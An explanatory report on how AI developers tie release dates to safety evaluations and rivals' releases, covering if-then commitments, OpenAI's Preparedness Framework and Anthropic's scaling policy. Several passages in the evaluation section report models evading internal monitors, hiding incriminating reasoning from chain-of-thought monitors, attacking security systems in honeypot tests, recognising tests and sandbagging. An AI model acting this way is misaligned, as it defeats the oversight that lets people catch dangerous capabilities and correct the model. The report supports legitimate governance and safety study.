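# Linking AI model release dates to safety evaluations and rival releases

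## What is a release-timing rule, and what can it depend on?

A release-timing rule sets in advance how far safety test results, competitors' releases, or both should move the date on which an AI model reaches customers or the public. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new large AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding agents, every few months. Before a release, the developer usually tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether the protections against such use work. The tests sometimes go badly, but a company that delays a release may lose customers to competitors that are preparing their own models.

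Most published rules are in safety frameworks, the documents that set out developers' policies on severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

### From a trained model to the public

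Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so what happens next is mostly a matter of who gets access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but five steps are enough for questions of timing.

A model's first users are the developer's own staff. This internal deployment often begins long before public release, and sometimes before training has finished. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training. A company can also use a model internally and never release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect the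 most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them.

Pre-release evaluation overlaps with this internal use. Testers examine the model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour, and its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the model's risk, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, limiting access, and protecting the weights from theft. If the results are acceptable, the developer may start with a limited release to chosen users, then move to a general release open to anyone who signs up. In both cases the model normally stays on servers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet.

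Under that arrangement, the developer can still patch the safeguards, close an account or switch the model off after release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 catalogue of such measures, recommends gradual release partly because a developer with a small group of users on a hosted service can update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption.

With an open-weight release, the last of the five steps, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models have "no undo button". People copy the file, pass it on and retrain it, and retraining can remove the safeguards at little cost. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw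 them once they are out. As an example of a sensible order, they describe the release of GLM-5.3 by Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Even the reversible steps can have lasting effects. A developer can switch off a hosted model, but rivals may already have used its answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes distillation as a way for advanced abilities to spread even from closed models. A misaligned or compromised model that is deployed internally for AI research could also poison the training data of its successors, and a rule that governs only the public launch date does not address that risk.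 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the risk as one reason for more disclosure.

### The if-then commitment

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the classic statement of how test results should affect timing. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has ability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or development itself, until they are.

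Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The commitment takes effect when a model can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon of this kind. Karnofsky calls this trigger a tripwire; most companies call it a capability threshold. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, but would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it.

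The commitment contains no date. The release date depends on when evaluators find the ability and when engineers finish the safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, describes the same structure as two thresholds in sequence. The first is for the ability, and the second is for whether the remaining risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. Any delay is the time a finished model spends between the two thresholds.

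These commitments can draw political support both from people who think dangerous abilities are imminent and from people who think they are decades off, because they require little of the second group beyond paying for the tests. Karnofsky acknowledged that no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability, so he suggested a buffer, with the "then" part taking effect when a model comes near the threshold. He also did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies, in the long run, from racing toward large commercial opportunities. The promise to delay has weakened at one company, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which recommends that Anthropic reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its safety framework.

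### The safety condition and the rival condition

In its simplest form, an if-then commitment has only a safety condition, so the release date depends on evaluation results and safeguards, not on what other companies do. This is a problem because if careful developers wait and careless ones don't, the careless ones end up with the customers and perhaps the most capable models.

Karnofsky therefore allowed for an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying once someone who does not comply is close to building a more capable model. This is a rival condition because the release date depends partly on other developers. METR had drafted a stricter version, which Karnofsky reprints. It would let a developer go ahead only after exhausting other ways of reducing the risk. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and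 push for limits on all developers, including itself.

A rival condition can refer to what competitors have built, what they have released, or how well they have protected it. Releases are the easiest to check because they are public and dated. Information about unreleased models is mostly rumour, and safeguards are hard to judge from outside even after launch.

### Four ways to combine them

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March the model fails a safety test because testers get it to give usable help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards. The engineers need until 1 July to build safeguards that pass. A rival's comparable model is due on 1 May, with safeguards no better than the ones that failed.

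If the rule is to release the model only when it is safe, whatever rivals do, the release date is 1 July. If the repair is delayed until December, the release is too, and the rival has the market to itself in the meantime.

Another developer might promise to delay release while it works on its safeguards, but only for as long as it is ahead. If its lead is two months and the repair takes four, it releases on 1 May, when the lead runs out and the repair is half done. If the rival were due in August instead, this rule would also give a release date of 1 July, because the repair would be finished before the lead ran out.

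A promise to wait only if rivals also wait works differently, although it sounds similar. The developer asks its rival to hold off. If the rival refuses and keeps to 1 May, the developer releases on 15 March as planned, which is the earliest of the possible dates. If the rival agrees, both wait until their models pass, which is the latest.

The remaining option is to relax the requirements if a rival has released an equally dangerous model. This rule has no effect until the rival releases its model on 1 May. The developer must then examine that model to confirm that it is as dangerous and as poorly protected as its own, which might take two weeks. It then lowers its requirements to a level its existing safeguards meet, and releases on 15 May. OpenAI's framework and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's both contain such a clause.

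The table adds two variations. In one, the rival's safeguards turn out to be sound, and in the other, the rival agrees to hold its model until both pass on 1 July.

| Rule | Rival releases on 1 May, weak safeguards | Rival releases on 1 May, sound safeguards | Rival holds until both models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only when safe | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July |
| Wait while ahead | 1 May | 1 May | 1 July |
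| Wait only if rivals also wait | 15 March | 15 March | 1 July |
| Relax if a rival has released something equally dangerous | 15 May | 1 July | 1 July |

All four rules give the same date when the rival holds, so the choice among them matters only when somebody else goes ahead. In the middle column, the rival goes ahead after doing its safety work. A developer that had promised only to wait while ahead would then put the only dangerous model on the market, simply because it had lost its lead. A literal reading of "wait only if rivals also wait" leads to the same result. Only the relaxation rule makes the developer consider whether the rival's model is dangerous, which requires somebody to find out.

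### Absolute and marginal risk

The case for relaxing rests on marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk, and marginal risk as the difference from some baseline, such as the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. For release timing, the contentious baseline is a competitor's model, where marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose.

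Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1.0 percent in a world without such models. The developer's unsafe model would raise it to 3.0 percent if it were the only one on the market, so its marginal risk before 1 May is 2.0 percentage points. Then the rival releases an equally dangerous model, which raises the chance to 3.0 percent. Adding the developer's model would now increase it only slightly, say by 0.2 points. The developer's model has the same capabilities as before, but its marginal risk has fallen by nine-tenths. With both models on the market, the absolute risk is 3.2 percent, which is higher than with either model alone.

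If ten more developers followed and each added another 0.2 points, each would satisfy a limit of 0.5 points per model, but the total would reach 5.2 percent. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's launch does not make OpenAI's model look safer on that measure. The Forum objects that fixed baselines could handicap developers whose competitors accept less stringent safeguards.

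The figure of 0.2 points is small only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues rate the first two assumptions as questionable and the third as unlikely. For some dangers, the reasoning fails altogether. If each of two models independently carries a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does so is just under 2 percent, and the rival's earlier release does not make the second any less dangerous. Relaxation is therefore easier to defend for misuse, where one model can substitute for another, than for loss of control.

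Whichever rule a company adopts, its commitment can be judged by whether it is specific and whether outsiders can verify that the company kept it. A commitment is specific if a reader could name in advance an act that would break it. In the invented case, the company would have to say which test counts, what score is a failure, and how close a rival's model must come to be "comparable". Outsiders would also have trouble verifying that commitment, because on 1 March only the developer's staff, and perhaps a few invited testers, know that the model has failed.

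## How can a safety evaluation hold back a release?

A failed test delays a release only if someone at the company has to act on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists who acts and in what order, so readers can follow a decision from the first test to the board.

OpenAI published this version, the second, on 15 April 2025 and announced a revision on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded that the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December, and its staff still use the old thresholds. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November model, sorts its tests by these thresholds.

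### One decision, step by step

Suppose OpenAI had built the model in the earlier example, which gave testers usable help with a biological weapon on 1 March. Its evaluators would first test a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task), because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Most of the tests are automated, and those in biology cover five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it. For each automated test, OpenAI chooses a score in advance that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold.

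OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of risk. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. The same two levels apply to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

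The evaluators put the scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It also considers how reliable the tests are and whatever other evidence it has, so a score above the chosen line does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

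If the model is rated High, OpenAI next prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each one, it describes the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

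In the example, the testers got past the safeguards, so the group would presumably choose the third option. The engineers would work until July, the company would write a new Safeguards Report, and the group would reconsider the release. The framework sets no minimum or maximum length for this delay.

### What each threshold blocks

Generally, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The requirements vary by area.

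| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same halt |

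The main requirement at the High level for self-improvement is therefore to protect the model from theft. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level, according to the system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Taken literally, the wording ends the halt once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which is easier than meeting one. But other passages require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI probably meant that the standard must be met. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, after delaying parts of its development and release. The revised framework was still unpublished at that point.

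### Who can overrule whom

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The final decision belongs to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject a recommendation and accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group's participation, since under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

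The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can ask for reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release does not need the committee's prior approval, so if the chief executive overrules the advisers, the launch goes ahead unless the board steps in. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it has not promised to publish the advisers' recommendation, so outsiders might never learn of a disagreement.

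OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The post is vaguer than the 2025 framework about who decides. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework sends every covered deployment to the group.

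### Stop, review or report

Companies set different consequences for a bad result. Their policies share some elements, but METR notes that each company takes its own approach to managing risk. By default, OpenAI does not release a model rated High until the company accepts the model's safeguards.

At Google DeepMind, a bad evaluation result triggers a review that can delay a launch. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's wording from that year, which requires a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan. The model can't become generally available until a governance body accepts the company's safety case, the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

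Meta's February 2025 framework comes closest to simply blocking a release. If Meta rates a model's risk as high, it withholds the model and limits access to a core research team until mitigations lower the rating to moderate. If it rates the risk as critical, it stops development. In August 2025, xAI instead set a numerical threshold for deployment, under which a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. This makes a failure easy to recognise, but it measures how reliably the system refuses, and a system can refuse reliably in a test even if the underlying model is dangerous.

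Some bad results do not stop a release at any company because no threshold covers them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. The 2025 framework treats undermining safeguards as a research topic and sets no threshold for it. If a High or Critical model has this ability, OpenAI must still make a sound case for its safeguards. OpenAI judged that its case was sound, and published the monitoring finding on the day it released the model.

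### Why results seldom give a clear yes or no

These procedures are complicated by the fact that evaluators often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, only that they cannot rule it out. A low score on a demanding test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has the ability, because the tests measure stand-ins, such as answering hard questions about laboratory work instead of making a pathogen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, acknowledges this asymmetry.

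OpenAI's practice has been to treat a model as having reached a risk threshold when it cannot show that the model is below it. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as "treated as" High in biology and cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level. This default matters a great deal for timing, because a company that waited for proof of danger could continue its work despite the same scores.

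The problem gets worse as models improve, because a test can no longer rule anything out once a model gets a perfect score. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data. It built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and had experts use the model to attack a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI based the classification on all of this evidence. Each extra round of testing takes time, so an evaluation can also delay a release even if the model eventually passes.

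A model can also pass an evaluation and later turn out to be more capable than the evaluation showed. Users find better prompts and build better scaffolds, so OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes the same view of its own results. It spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI still said the results showed only the models' minimum capabilities.

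Passing a safety evaluation on launch day is provisional. OpenAI promises to follow new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed", but sets no schedule. For an open-weight model, which the company could not patch later, its framework calls for testers to try retraining the model before release.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is a further weakness of behavioural tests. OpenAI ran a "honeypot" test in which a model faced extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and had the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra in none. The result could mean that Astra respects limits, or that it had learned what such a test looks like. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its system card. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability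 across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

The blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor while scoring about the same on most alignment tests, and argues that the company is therefore losing ground. The warning seems right, although the size of the effect is hard to know. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a particular problem for a rule based on capability thresholds, because it makes a dangerous model look as if it needs no safeguards. The remedy in OpenAI's framework is to find a way around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true score. That works only if someone first suspects the model of sandbagging, and Astra could underperform without detection when testers told it to.

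### "Sufficient" without a number

People who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about its safeguards. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no probability that would be low enough. Other companies have not solved this either; METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

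Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it should be. When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

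It is hard to tell from the percentage alone whether a 91.5 percent refusal rate is good. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent, of getting through at least once. The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra has other safeguards behind its refusals, including classifiers that detect misuse and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. With those safeguards, 91.5 percent might be plenty, even if it might be far too low on its own.

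This is a reason to judge the safeguards as a whole, as OpenAI does, but not to leave the required level of confidence unstated. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards state no level of assurance. The criticism is fair as far as release dates are concerned, because a company under pressure to launch can follow the written procedure in full and still lower the level of confidence it requires.

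### Testing time as a rule of its own

A simpler way to hold back a release is to require a minimum period of testing. The launch waits for a set number of days whatever the results, so nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous.

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. Both wordings allow exceptions. The Code's figure also covers evaluation in general, so a company might satisfy it with four weeks of testing by its own staff and still give outsiders only a few days.

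That would not be unusual. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of the better-documented cases. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

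| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
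| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the standard. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 working days before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The evaluation took three weeks, or about 15 working days. For the two 2026 releases, the documented periods were a third of the standard or less. SecureBio's eight days, from 2 to 9 April, included at most six working days.

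These figures are not a fair sample of the industry, because many developers do not disclose how long outside testers had. Outsiders tested some earlier models for longer. For GPT-4o, outside experts started about two and a half months before launch, but they were red-teaming, which means probing successive versions for faults. That is not directly comparable with a structured evaluation of a nearly finished model.

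A short testing window can leave an evaluator without a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment. A strict 20-day rule would have delayed the launch until late February, and Apollo might have had time to reach a conclusion.

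Testers may have had more time with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and it released Astra on 3 September. A tester who started on the day of the announcement would have had 19 working days, nearly the standard period. But OpenAI had delayed the launch to strengthen safeguards, not to meet a minimum testing time.

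The effect of a minimum testing period depends on when the clock starts. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the version that outsiders test can differ from the one that customers get. METR, for example, spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier version. If every change restarts the clock, a developer that finds a fault three days before launch must wait another four weeks to release the fix, which gives it a reason to leave the fault alone. But if the clock never restarts, a developer can hand over an early version, let the 20 days run, and release something that nobody outside has tested. A workable rule would probably restart the clock only for changes large enough to affect the results, and someone would have to decide which changes those are.

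## What have companies promised to do about their rivals?

OpenAI made the oldest such promise in its 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

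OpenAI does not appear to have acted on this promise. It alone would decide whether the other project had suitable values, and a company can usually find fault with a competitor's values. Later promises are more modest. They cover how long a company will wait and what safeguards it will use while it continues to compete.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains the most detailed of the later promises. Anthropic added the appendix in version 3.0, in February 2026. The table is based on version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

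| Scenario | What must be true | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon do so | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
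| Competitors with strong safety measures | Every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" | To delay development and deployment until its own protections match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor with one better safeguard | The safeguard significantly improves on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

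The first promise is a version of "wait while ahead". That rule's worst fault is that it lets a developer release a dangerous model as soon as a careful rival catches up. The second promise fixes this, because under Appendix A Anthropic would still have to wait until its safeguards were as good as the rival's.

Neither promise covers a careless rival that is close behind. The first no longer applies because Anthropic has lost its clear lead. The second depends on every competitor, so it lapses if four have excellent safeguards and a fifth does not. Anthropic left this gap on purpose, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

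Uncertainty also makes it easier for Anthropic to go ahead. The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Its promise to wait while ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, so a credible rumour about a secretive competitor's unreleased model might keep it from ever taking effect.

The third scenario has more to do with what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a race to the top than with timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's promise to copy a competitor's better safeguard puts the same pressure on Anthropic, at least when the safeguard is affordable.

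### What counts as "highly capable"

The two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, by which Anthropic means models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Failing a test on biological weapons, as the model in the earlier example did, would not by itself trigger Appendix A. For such weapons, Anthropic makes a separate promise, which does not depend on rivals, to keep protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) set. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls and measures against theft of the weights.

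A model crosses the research threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

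Doubling the rate of progress is a very large change because the gains multiply. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Twice that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

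Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its previous rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI tools keep progress at a ninefold yearly gain when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. AI is then responsible for half the progress in the compounding sense (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall rate has not risen. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is likely to continue, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

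This is a higher bar than Anthropic used before. Until February 2026, a model reached the company's lower research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher there. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than the company liked. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

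The new threshold is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the company's models below it. Webull, an investment platform, reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) had reviewed the research section of the first such report, from February, and expected Anthropic to update the public version afterwards. The promises to delay have probably never come into force, and Anthropic itself decides when they do.

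### The pledge that Appendix A replaced

Anthropic's earlier policies took the opposite approach. The first, in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central sentence, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Later versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection.

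A footnote made that pledge conditional. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments. Williams and colleagues record that the October 2024 version was much broader. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, and if that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

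Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy as starting from strong safeguards and allowing lower ones if competitors fell short. Version 3.0 instead starts from weaker promises and adds stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The demanding standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. One of them is security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

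Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause would not make the world safe if the others continued. It argues that a pause could make things worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace while the responsible ones lost their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

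A second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. This argument is uncomfortable for the company because it amounts to admitting that commercial pressure could distort its safety assessments. If-then commitments in general have this problem, and it gets worse as the required action becomes more burdensome.

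### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that people relied on Anthropic's pledge and that abandoning it will make them less willing to trust the company, or any agreement between AI companies and governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, given that it was not going to keep its word, but he thinks it should still face consequences. Other developers can reasonably ask why they should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

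Anthropic writes in the new policy that it "will delay" in the first two scenarios, so Mowshowitz went slightly too far when, in a second post two days later, he described the policy as a plan of action in which nothing is a commitment. But Anthropic can change these promises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. It issued four revisions between April and July 2026, but none removed the promises to delay, and one strengthened the Trust's powers.

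Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper set out the if-then commitment, led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. He acknowledges that the biggest change in that version is the move away from an implied promise to pause. In defence of the change, he says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He saw the early commitments as a route to broad agreement and then to regulation, but he no longer thinks sufficient regulation is likely. He also stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, and claims that the highest level of security on RAND's scale isn't currently possible for anyone.

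The point about wording is weaker than the point about politics. The old exception applied only if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold, or came close, without equivalent safeguards, so a careful reader of the footnote would still have expected the pledge to hold until that happened. Anthropic never invoked the exception. It changed the rule in anticipation of a situation in which one developer pauses while others race on with weak protections, and it still writes in version 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

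The most useful assessment comes from Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, because they changed their minds while writing it. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was real and might have pushed governments to act, while a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment would not. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises and skip the new transparency measures.

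Williams and Freund changed their minds after considering what Anthropic could realistically have done. It could have kept the pledge and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the pledge and used the exit it allowed, which would have given the company an incentive to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which Williams and Freund prefer to a promise that the company would not have kept. They still wanted firmer unilateral commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

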